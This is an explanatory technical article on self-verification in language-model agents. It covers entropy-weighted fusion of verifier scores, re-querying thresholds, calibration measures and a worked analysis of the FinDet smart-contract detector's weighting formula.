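# Self-verification in language-model agents by entropy-weighted verifier scores and re-querying

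## What it means for an agent to check its own decisions

In self-verification, a language model checks an answer or action before anyone relies on it, to make its output more reliable. This matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action (such as running a command, issuing a payment or steering a robot), receives the result and then chooses the next one. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer after reading it, but an agent may send a wrong payment before a person looks.

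An agent can check a decision by asking the same model a single yes-or-no question. It can also have several verifiers score each proposal and combine the scores with a formula that gives uncertain verifiers less weight. If the combined score is low, the agent tries the task again. Both checks help only if the verifier can tell right proposals from wrong ones, and a model that has just made a mistake may well repeat it while checking.

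### One decision from proposal to action

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer complains that the shop charged her twice for a $60 order. The proposer, the model that produces the answer or action under review, suggests refunding $60 to her card.

Before the money moves, one or more verifiers judge the suggestion. A verifier can be a model or an ordinary program. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, assessors, critics, examiners and reward models among the many names for verifiers. The shop might call the proposer's own model again, call a model from another developer, and run a program that searches the payment log for two identical charges. Only the first of these is self-verification, because the same model proposes and verifies, even if the new call starts with a fresh context. In same-family verification, the verifier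 is another model from the same developer's series. In cross-family verification, it is a model from a different series.

A verifier is more useful if it returns a confidence distribution instead of a single verdict. The distribution gives each possible verdict a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. In the refund example, the possible verdicts are "right", "wrong amount", "wrong customer" and "cannot tell".

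A fusion rule then combines the verifiers' scores into one score or verdict. Some rules use votes. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), several models each vote Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious on a piece of simulation work. One Malicious vote fails the work, while one Reject vote, or too large a share of Concern votes, sends it back for revision. Entropy-weighted fusion instead gives more weight to verifiers whose confidence distributions are more concentrated.

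Finally, the agent uses a threshold to decide whether to accept the output, re-query or refer the decision to a person. In a re-query, the agent asks the proposer again, with the same prompt, a changed prompt or the verifier's feedback. For example, the controller in *RingMoClaw* (2026), a system for remote-sensing research, accepts an output if its overall score is at least 0.75 and one component score is at most 0.30. Outputs that don't meet both conditions go back for revision if their overall score is at least 0.45, and fail if it is lower. If critical evidence is missing, the controller escalates regardless of the score.

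The loop also needs a way to stop. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) caps the number of rounds per query. If the answer still fails its checks after the last round, the system gives a person the candidate answer, the failed checks and a list of the minimum extra information it needs. The refund agent would likewise pay, try again, or refer the case to an employee.

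### Entropy measures decisiveness

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible verdicts, and a verdict with probability zero adds nothing. If one verdict gets all the probability, the entropy is zero. A verifier that puts 95% on "right", 5% on "wrong amount" and nothing on the other two verdicts has an entropy of about 0.20, using natural logarithms. A verifier that spreads its probability 40, 30, 20 and 10% has an entropy of about 1.28, close to the maximum for four verdicts, which is log 4 or about 1.39.

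Many systems turn entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from one. The concentrated distribution then scores about 0.86 and the spread-out one about 0.08, so an entropy-weighted rule using these scores would weight the first verifier about eleven times as heavily as the second.

Entropy measures how decisive a verifier is, not whether it is correct. The formula contains only the probabilities, so moving the 95% from "right" to "wrong amount" leaves the entropy at 0.20. If the customer paid part of the duplicate charge with a $10 voucher and the correct refund is $50, the verifier with 95% on "right" is mistaken but still gets the most weight.

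Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct judgments, could connect the two. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 95% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence are correct. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026), which uses entropy over an agent's candidate actions to decide when to request a critique, shows that the largest probability in a distribution with entropy H is always at least e^(−H). If the probabilities are the true chances of each option being correct, then picking the top option is wrong with probability at most 1 − e^(−H). This limit is about 18% for the concentrated distribution above and 72% for the spread-out one. A badly calibrated model's error rate can exceed this limit.

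Repeating the question does not solve this problem. Uncertainty can be estimated by sampling a model many times and measuring how much its answers vary, but *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) notes that such estimates can be overconfident when the mistakes are consistent. For example, ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of systems that act on a model's uncertainty, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn that weighting by miscalibrated confidence may amplify errors instead of correcting them.

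### What an acceptance is worth

Two rates describe how well a verifier works. The true-accept rate (TPR in most papers) is the share of correct proposals it accepts, and the false-accept rate (FPR) is the share of wrong proposals it accepts. The person running the agent usually cares about a third quantity, accepted precision, which is the share of accepted proposals that are correct.

It follows from the two rates and from p, the share of proposals that are correct before any checking. Correct proposals that pass make up p·TPR of the total, and wrong proposals that pass make up (1 − p)·FPR, so

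accepted precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose the proposer is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proposals. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 proposals at two false-accept rates.

| | False-accept rate 0.4 | False-accept rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong, accepted | 120 | 210 |
| Correct, rejected | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, rejected | 180 | 90 |
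| Accepted precision | 84% | 75% |

With no verifier, precision would be 70%. A verifier with a false-accept rate of 0.4 raises it by fourteen points, and one with a rate of 0.7 raises it by only five, although both accept correct work at the same rate. The more lenient verifier also accepts more proposals (840 against 750), so an operator who watched only the acceptance rate might think it was the better one.

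The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that an accepted proposal is correct equal the odds before checking multiplied by TPR/FPR. If the two rates are equal, the check adds no information, even if the verifier rejects most proposals. The result also depends on the starting odds. If p is 0.3 instead of 0.7, only 49% of accepted proposals are correct for the verifier with a false-accept rate of 0.4. A verifier that works well on routine tasks can therefore be close to useless on hard ones, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same.

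A fusion rule changes both the true-accept rate and the false-accept rate. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of models that accept a database query only if every judge agrees, and it tests correctness by executing the queries. Suppose such a jury has three verifiers, each with a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.4. If their errors were independent, the jury would accept about 73% of correct proposals and 6.4% of wrong ones, and at p = 0.7 accepted precision would rise to about 96%. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, precision would be 84%, the same as with one verifier. Real panels fall between these two cases. Their position is measured by the effective number of verifiers, which is the number of independent verifiers that would carry as much information as the panel with correlated errors.

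### From backward reasoning to verifiers with tools

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of self-verification for language models. Earlier work had trained separate verifiers on human annotations. To avoid this training, Weng and colleagues had the model work backwards from its own answers.

The model first generates several candidate answers to a word problem. For each candidate, it rewrites the question and answer as a statement ("Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam"), adds that statement to the problem, replaces one of the original numbers with X and solves for X. If the candidate is right, X should equal the hidden number. The model repeats this several times, hiding different numbers in turn, and picks the candidate with the most matches. For questions without numbers to hide, the model judges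 whether all the statements are true together.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the backward check raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1% with the stronger of the two models tested, but only from 13.84% to 13.92% with the weaker one. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers and needs less compute, reached 78.00% with the stronger model. Adding the backward check to the vote raised this slightly, to 78.32%.

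Some later verifiers look for evidence outside the model. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model that rated its own answers to HotpotQA questions did little better than guessing, at 54%, while a version with access to external tools was much better at separating true answers from false ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared a model as verifier with a sound verifier, a program that never misjudges an answer. When the model checked itself, results on reasoning and planning problems were worse than those from a single unchecked query. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), models may suggest what to test and may inspect the results, but ordinary code computes every passing verdict.

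*AgentV-RL* (2026) still uses a backward check, in a different form. It runs one verification forward and another backward and accepts a solution only if both approve. Some verifiers write no reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge that returns only label probabilities and passes uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model. The judge came within three points of GPT-6, at 0.36% of the fee, where the verdict could be read directly from the text. It fell behind in maths, code and logic, where a judge has to work the verdict out, so it is less suited to checking an agent that writes code.

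### Systems that put the parts together

Most published systems implement part of the procedure. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats entropy-weighted voting as a standard baseline for combining judges, without re-querying. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) does not use entropy weights, but has a model score each agent step and adds a reflection only if the score falls below a threshold.

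*LipoAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, but it has only one verifier and so does not combine verifier scores. It predicts how well lipid molecules deliver mRNA into cells, on a ten-level scale, and computes confidence from the entropy H as 1 − H/log 10. It accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to the verifier, which checks whether the stated reasoning fits the predicted level and returns corrections if it does not. If the predictor and verifier still disagree after three rounds, a human expert decides. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, accuracy rose from 70.4% after fine-tuning to 76.8% with the full loop, though some of that gain may come from the expert.

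At least two systems do join entropy-based weighting with conditional re-querying. The earlier is SAMALM, by Wang, Obi and Min (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Actor-Critic Framework for Social Robot Navigation*. Several robots move through a simulated crowd, and a language model proposes each robot's velocity. A local critic scores each robot's move and a global critic scores the team. The combined score is

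Z = ω × (average local score) + (1 − ω) × (global score)

If Z falls below a threshold, the system queries every robot whose own score is below Z again and includes the critics' reasons, such as that the move would bring the robot too close to a particular pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues use an unusual entropy in SAMALM. They divide each local critic's score by the sum of the local scores and take the entropy of those shares. High entropy therefore means that the local critics gave similar scores, and it raises their weight relative to the global critic's. This entropy doesn't measure how sure any one critic is, and it is a weak signal of disagreement. If three local critics give 90, 60 and 30, the entropy is still 92% of its maximum, which leaves the global critic with 8% of the weight, ignoring the paper's adjustable scaling constant.

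Using GPT-4o, SAMALM succeeded in an average of 56% of runs across three settings, compared with 42% without critics. The version without critics also lacks the fusion rule and the re-queries, so the comparison is good evidence for checking as a whole but can't isolate the effect of the entropy formula.

The other system uses entropy in the ordinary sense. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) have one model generate several candidate solutions, judge each against a list of criteria as satisfied, violated or unknown, and repair the best ones if necessary. A judgment gets less weight as its entropy or its probability of "unknown" rises, and no weight if it cites no evidence. For example, a judgment of 90% satisfied, 5% violated and 5% unknown gets a weight of about 0.61. The model writes new candidates only if the best score is below 0.5 or at least three judgments on required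 criteria remain unresolved. The system combines repeated judgments by one model, and Tomihari and Ichikawa, who call their formula a heuristic, concede that such judgments may depend on each other.

The method was compared with one that only picks a winner from the original candidates, using two models and eight benchmarks. It did better in nine of the sixteen combinations, tied in four and did worse in three, but the differences were not shown to be statistically significant. The strongest evidence for it comes from programming problems for which all five original candidates were wrong, so picking among them could not give a correct answer. It found a correct solution for 18 of 117 such problems with Gemma 4 31B and for 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B. On problems where at least one original candidate was correct, however, the final answer was wrong 18 times with Gemma and eight times with Qwen.

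## Where verifier scores and their uncertainty come from

Entropy weighting needs a probability for each possible verdict, but a language model normally returns only text. Developers have five main ways to get a score with some measure of uncertainty.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per judgment | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text output | A few extra tokens | Runs too high |
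| Probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One short call | Sticks near 0 or 1 |
| Expected rating | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | One call per criterion and repetition | Hides how divided the verifier is |
| Repeated sampling | Text output | Five calls or more | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Altered wordings | Text output | Up to about 25 calls | Can still settle on a wrong answer |

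### Stated percentages

The simplest way to get a verifier score is to ask the model for one, for example by ending the prompt with "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that this refund is correct." This works with any model, but the number need not match how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that stated confidence becomes inflated and unreliable as an agent's context grows and fills with noisy observations.

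If there are more than two verdicts, one percentage doesn't determine the entropy. Suppose a verifier has four verdicts to choose from and puts 80% on "right". If it puts the other 20% on "wrong amount", the entropy is 0.50. If it splits the 20% evenly among the other three verdicts, the entropy is 0.72. The prompt therefore has to ask for a percentage for every verdict.

### The probability of "yes" and expected ratings

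A developer can also read the model's internal probabilities. In the P(True) method, the developer shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). P(True) takes little computation and directly gives a distribution over two verdicts. However, Oh and colleagues note that most leading models do not consistently provide token probabilities.

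P(True) can also saturate. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TOPReward, a robotics scorer built on P(True), and found that its score tended to jump to 1.0 almost as soon as a robot started a task. The score then couldn't track progress in attempts that eventually failed. Because a probability of 1.0 has zero entropy, an entropy-weighted rule would give such a scorer the highest possible weight.

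Kwok and colleagues propose using a longer rating scale and keeping all the probabilities. Their prompt asks a model to rate two candidate solutions from 1 to 20, with letters standing in for the numbers. An ordinary judge returns the likeliest rating. Their method multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the results:

score = Σ p(rating) × rating

If a verifier assigns 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the solution's score is 4.4. If it assigns 90% to 4 and 10% to 5 for another solution, that solution scores 4.1. An ordinary judge would give both solutions a 4.

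On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the ordinary judge produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while the expected rating produced no ties. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the correct solution scored higher in 73.1% of pairs using one rating token and in 77.5% using twenty.

Using the expected rating breaks ties between solutions, but sometimes in favor of the wrong one. Kwok and colleagues scored one pair of solutions 100 times. A judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct solution 12 times and tied the other 88. The expected rating on the same scale favored the correct solution 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. Tossing a coin for each of the judge's ties would have given about 56 correct choices, so the real improvement is about 13, much smaller than the rise from 12 to 69. With a twenty-point scale, the correct solution was preferred 77 times.

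Another drawback of using an expected rating for fusion is that it doesn't show how widely the verifier's probability is spread. A verifier that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 20 gets the same score, 10.5, as one that splits it evenly between 10 and 11. Entropy doesn't separate them either, since it ignores the distance between ratings and is log 2 (about 0.69) in both cases. For ordered ratings, variance is a better measure of doubt.

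Kwok and colleagues also averaged over repeated evaluations and over three narrower criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. Sixteen repetitions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with a single criterion and 78.3% with all three. Their main experiments use eight repetitions of all three criteria, or 24 evaluations per pair. Repetition averages out random variation between evaluations but does not remove consistent bias.

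### Entropy over words, meanings and verdicts

Papers in this field use "entropy" for at least three different quantities, and only one of them is the entropy in entropy-weighted fusion.

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the next token, usually averaged over the whole answer. It can be high even when the likely answers differ only in wording. If the refund agent is equally likely to begin with "Refund $60" or "Send back $60", the entropy at the first word is 0.69 nats, although both answers lead to the same payment.

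Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The developer samples the model several times, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy from each group's share of the samples. If three of five samples say $60 and two say $50, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67, regardless of how the model words each answer.

Fusion uses verdict entropy, which measures how widely a verifier spreads its probability over judgments of a single fixed proposal. Verdict entropy can be low when semantic entropy is high. For example, the proposer's samples may be split between $60 and $50 while a verifier with access to the payment log puts 95% probability on "wrong amount". A developer without token probabilities can estimate verdict entropy by sampling the verifier, but the estimate is coarse, since five samples over two verdicts can only give an entropy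 of 0, 0.50 or 0.67.

Sampling still misses errors that the model repeats. Suppose a model is asked which cancer kills the most women in the United States, and it answers "breast cancer" all five times. The correct answer is lung cancer, but the five answers form one group with a share of 5/5, so the semantic entropy is −log 1 = 0.

### Asking the question in other words

A model may answer one wording of a question incorrectly and another correctly. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, use this inconsistency in a method called DiverseAgentEntropy. The model first writes new questions that can't be answered without knowing the answer to the original. For the cancer question, these include which organ the deadliest cancer affects and what its most common symptom is. The final set has five questions: the original, a paraphrase and, where possible, three that approach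 the subject from different angles.

Five copies of the same model each answer one question, then discuss the original question in pairs. In each round, a copy receives the question and latest answer of another copy whose answer differs, then keeps or changes its own answer. The discussion ends when all copies give the same answer, no copy has changed its answer for two rounds, or the round limit is reached.

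The method then gives less weight to copies that changed their answers often. If the discussion lasts R rounds and copy j changes its answer in r_j of them, its weight is

w_j = (R − r_j + 1) / Σ (R − r_k + 1)

where the sum runs over all copies. Suppose that after four rounds three copies have never changed their answer, one has changed once and one has changed three times. The numerators are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2. If the last copy says "breast cancer" and the others say "lung cancer", the wrong answer gets a weight of 2/21, or about 10%, instead of the 20% it would get in a plain vote. The entropy of the final answers falls from 0.50 to 0.31. In its stricter version, the method declines to answer if the entropy is above 0.67, the value for a three-to-two split.

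These weights are higher for copies with more stable answers and don't depend on entropy. A copy that never changes a wrong answer therefore gets full weight. When Feng and colleagues made one copy keep repeating a plausible wrong answer, performance declined slightly.

The evaluation used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five sets of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.792 with semantic entropy to 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.694 to 0.713 for Llama 3 70B. The largest gain was on FreshQA with Claude, from 0.719 for the best alternative to 0.836. With Llama, P(True) did better than the method on questions containing false assumptions, at 0.698 against 0.673.

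The method needs about 25 calls per question, compared with five or six for most sampling methods, and it doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated errors. Feng and colleagues tried it on 50 questions that the models could not answer. The copies converged on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and kept disagreeing in 36%. In the remaining 10%, they converged on a wrong answer, which brings the entropy back to zero. The tests also used short factual questions, where it is easy to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, while two sequences of agent actions are much harder to compare.

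### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts judgments into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct judgments, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgments in bin b and N is the total. For example, suppose 100 judgments fall into two bins. The first has 60 judgments with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. The second has 40 judgments with an average confidence of 60%, and 22 of them (55%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

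A verifier can have a low ECE without being useful. In this example, 67 of the 100 judgments are correct. A verifier that reported 67% every time would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it could not tell a good proposal from a bad one. Conversely, halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin calibration. Feng and colleagues describe their method as more calibrated because its AUROC is higher, and Kwok and colleagues use the same word for scores that separate right from wrong more reliably. Both results are about ranking, but entropy weights depend on the probabilities themselves, so they need calibration as well.

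A developer who has examples with known outcomes can train a model to learn how much weight to give each kind of confidence. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) split maths problems into subtasks and trained a classifier on human labels, using stated, token-based and sampling-based confidence along with other features such as scores from a model judge. The classifier identified failed subtasks with an average accuracy of about 88%. For the largest dataset, they kept only the 973 of 1,975 subtasks on which all three annotators agreed, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the classifier handles ambiguous cases.

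### Confidence before, during and after a task

A developer can ask for an estimate of an agent's chance of success at several points in a long task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at these points on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. The study used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the same model always did the task and made the estimate.

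Before the task, the estimating agent saw only the problem and the code. During the task, it saw the work done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In a second version of this final review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The estimating agents could not run tests, so the study measures how well models judge code by reading it. The table gives average estimates next to the share of tasks each model solved.

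| Model | Solved | Before | At 75% of steps | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The models' estimates of success were no better at ranking successful tasks above failed ones after the models saw the finished work. AUROC was 0.62 before the task and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. These differences are not statistically significant, because 100 tasks leave wide margins of error (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's AUROC before the task). The evidence that the models were overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that early estimates rank tasks better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing model raises its estimate when a code change looks plausible. In one case, an agent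 gave a 45% chance of success before the task because it might not find the right setting name, then gave 82% after seeing tidy code that turned out to be wrong.

Confidence fell during the task in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned some runs that went on to succeed.

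Asking the models to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the prompts tested. It lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per task. However, GPT's estimates dropped about as much on correct changes as on wrong ones. Refitting GPT's ordinary estimates to known outcomes lowered its ECE to 0.01 without the more expensive prompt. Gemini's and Claude's estimates dropped more on wrong changes, which suggests that the search found real problems, but these differences were also not statistically significant.

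In this study, entropy weighting would give a typical Gemini estimate nearly eight times the weight of a typical GPT one, although Gemini's estimates barely separated success from failure. Before the task, Gemini's estimates averaged 99% and GPT's averaged 70%. On the 0-to-1 confidence scale from the first section, those averages score 0.92 and 0.12. Checking whether the models agreed would not have exposed the problem. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before the task in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

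### Why a step is harder to score than an answer

A verifier that checks an agent's next step has to predict what the step will do, whereas a finished answer already contains everything needed to judge it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a shell command that is valid and relevant but fails because a file or a permission is missing, which may not be apparent from the command's text.

Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty of a whole run as a sum:

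U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

Each term in the sum depends on everything that came before it. The agent's model can't easily estimate the uncertainty of observations, such as user replies and tool results, because they come from outside the model. When Oh and colleagues used an agent's model to estimate the probability of a simulated user's messages, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them.

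Uncertainty can also fall during a run, for example when the refund agent asks the customer for a receipt. Averaging uncertainty across steps misses this. Oh and colleagues tested such averages on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Token likelihood, token entropy and stated confidence predicted success or failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty dropped more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

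Entropy over an agent's actions can also be high because a step has several good options. The refund agent might be equally likely to search the payment log or ask for a receipt, and either would be fine. A verifier judging each action separately could accept both with confidence, which is a reason to use verdict entropy here. All of these measures are hard to test step by step, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn.

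Zeng and colleagues' Critic Experience Bank draws on what happened after similar past steps. A critic first estimates whether a proposed step will advance the task. Once the task is over, a model reads the whole run five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. The system stores each step with its context, result, label and the critic's original confidence. For each new step, it retrieves the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones and adds them to the critic's prompt. The same model acts, criticises and labels, so the new information comes from the environment.

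Zeng and colleagues tested the method with three models on four sets of web, phone and command-line tasks. It had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE in all twelve combinations. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of web-navigation tasks, ECE was 0.396 for P(True) and 0.176 for the experience bank, and AUROC rose from 0.623 to 0.704. Without the stored records, the same critic had an ECE of 0.318. Retrieving only productive examples gave an ECE of 0.241, so the records of failure provide much of the benefit. The bank starts empty and helps little until the agent has completed some tasks.

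These figures also depend on how steps are labelled. The main evaluation on Mind2Web counts a step as correct only if it matches a reference, so valid alternatives count as errors. When a model judge accepted other reasonable steps, P(True)'s ECE fell to 0.314 and the experience bank's to 0.076. Strict labels therefore caused some of the apparent overconfidence, but much of P(True)'s error remained.

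Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out steps for review. Under the strict labels, 19.4% of the Mind2Web steps were correct. After the half with the lowest confidence was set aside, 28.8% of the remaining steps were correct when confidence was measured with the experience bank, but only 11.4% when it was measured by average token entropy. An agent using entropy would therefore have sent more of its correct steps to a reviewer and carried out more of the wrong ones.

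## How entropy weights combine several scores

Entropy-weighted fusion gives more weight to decisive verifiers, but how much more depends on the formula that turns entropy into a weight. With some formulas, one very confident verifier can outweigh all the others combined.

### Six views of one smart contract

*Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called FinDet that works this way. A smart contract is a blockchain program that moves funds automatically when certain conditions hold. Some attackers write contracts that steal money through flaws in other contracts, and FinDet is designed to detect these attack contracts before they go live.

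Attackers usually publish only the compiled code, which language models read poorly, so FinDet first translates it into English with fixed templates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, then uses this text to write a general summary of the contract and a more detailed account of any suspicious functions. An ordinary program traces the routes money could take out of the contract and adds them to the detailed account.

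The same model then judges the contract six times. One prompt contains the general information and another the attack-specific information. The other four repeat these two prompts with a hint that the answer should be "adversarial" or "benign". Liu and colleagues reason that a hint should have little effect when the model is confident in its answer and more when it is uncertain. FinDet runs all six prompts for every contract, even when the early answers are clear.

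For each prompt, the model ranks four labels (adversarial, suspicion, uncertain and benign) and gives each a percentage, with a total of 100. FinDet combines the six answers, or views, as follows:

1. It computes the entropy H of each view.
2. It gives each view the weight w = 1/(H + 0.000001). The small constant prevents division by zero.
3. Within each view, the top-ranked label earns 3 points and the others earn 2, 1 and 0.
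4. It multiplies each view's points by the view's weight, adds them up for each label and divides by the total, so that the four label scores sum to one.
5. It adds the scores for adversarial and suspicion. If this adversarial score is above 0.5, the verdict is that the contract is malicious.

The percentages affect only the ranking and the weight, so a view of 94, 3, 2 and 1% assigns the same points as a view of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Each view assigns exactly six points, of which adversarial and suspicion together receive between one and five. The adversarial score therefore always lies between 0.17 and 0.83, even if all six views are completely certain.

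### One confident view against two hesitant ones

An example with three views shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose two low-confidence views each assign 40% to adversarial, 30% to suspicion, 20% to uncertain and 10% to benign. One high-confidence view assigns 95% to benign and 5% to uncertain.

Each hesitant view has an entropy of 1.28 and a weight of 0.78, while the confident view has an entropy of 0.20 and a weight of 5.04. The table shows the points and the totals.

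| Label | Points from each hesitant view | Points from the confident view | Total, equal weights | Total, entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.69 |
| Suspicion | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8.16 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11.64 |
| Benign | 0 | 3 | 3 | 15.11 |

With equal weights, the adversarial score is 11/18, or 0.61, and the verdict is "malicious". With entropy weights it is 12.85/39.60, or 0.32, and the verdict is "harmless". (The table ranks suspicion above adversarial in the confident view, where both have 0%. The opposite order gives the same result, since FinDet adds the two labels together.)

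It would take seven hesitant views to outweigh the confident one, so in FinDet's set of six, a single view this confident could outweigh the other five.

Whether the confident view should prevail depends on how often such a view is right. Suppose malicious and harmless contracts are equally common, the views make independent errors, and the hesitant views are right 70% of the time, which matches the 70% they assign to adversarial and suspicion together. Given only the two hesitant views, the odds that the contract is malicious are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The confident view should prevail only if it is right more than about 84% of the time. If its 95% confidence is accurate, it should prevail, but if it is right only 80% of the time, the entropy-weighted verdict is a mistake.

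Entropy is calculated from the stated probabilities alone, so it can't show whether a confident score that differs from the others is correct. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same difficulty with an entropy-weighted ensemble of language models, where the weights could not distinguish whether a low-entropy prediction that differed from the rest was right or wrong.

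The reversal also depends on FinDet's use of rank points. If FinDet averaged the percentages instead, the two malicious labels would together get 47% even with equal weights, and the verdict would be "harmless". Averaging takes each view's confidence into account once, whereas rank points discard it and the entropy weights then restore it in a much stronger form.

### Limiting the weight of one view

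FinDet's formula has a weakness when a view is completely certain. A view that puts 99% on one label and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.056 and a weight of about 18. A view that puts 100% on one label has zero entropy and a weight of one million. The extra percentage point multiplies the weight by about 56,000, so that view alone decides the verdict. A scorer that saturates at 1.0, as TOPReward did, would regularly cause this problem.

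A common alternative is the normalised weight

w = 1 − H/log K

where K is the number of labels. This is the 0-to-1 confidence score from the first section, used as a weight.

The normalised weight fixes the problem at 100% by limiting how large a weight can get, but it lets the weights of uncertain views shrink towards zero. In the example above, the uncertain views' weights fall to 0.077 each, while the confident view gets 0.857. The confident view now has eleven times the weight of each uncertain view, up from about six times, and the adversarial score drops further, to 0.27.

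A developer can limit the extra weight a confident view gets by adding a larger constant to the entropy. With 1/(H + 1) and four labels, no view can have more than about 2.4 times the weight of another. The table compares the formulas on the same three views, then again with the confident view changed to put 100% on benign and keep the other labels in the same order.

| Weight | Confident view's advantage at 95% | Adversarial score at 95% | Adversarial score at 100% |
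|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1/(H + 0.000001) | 6.4 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1 − H/log 4 | 11.2 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1/(H + 1) | 1.9 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

With the larger constant, the verdict stays "malicious" at 95% and changes at 100%, both by a small margin. The right constant depends on how far a developer can trust the stated probabilities, and checking that requires examples with known outcomes.

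### How well FinDet works

Liu and colleagues collected 455 malicious contracts and 20,000 harmless ones and tested FinDet on five random samples, each containing a fifth of the data. FinDet caught 92.31% of the malicious contracts and wrongly flagged 4.83% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.9374. Skyeye, the better of two earlier detectors trained on labelled contracts, reached 0.9049.

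Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, although harmless contracts are 44 times as common in this data. At FinDet's rates, the full collection would produce about 420 correct alarms and 966 false ones, so only 30% of flagged contracts would be malicious. Skyeye caught fewer malicious contracts (81.32%), but at its false-alarm rate of 0.34%, about 84% of its alarms would be correct. Users can lower FinDet's false-alarm rate to 0.03% by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but it then misses more attacks.

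Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the fusion method separately.

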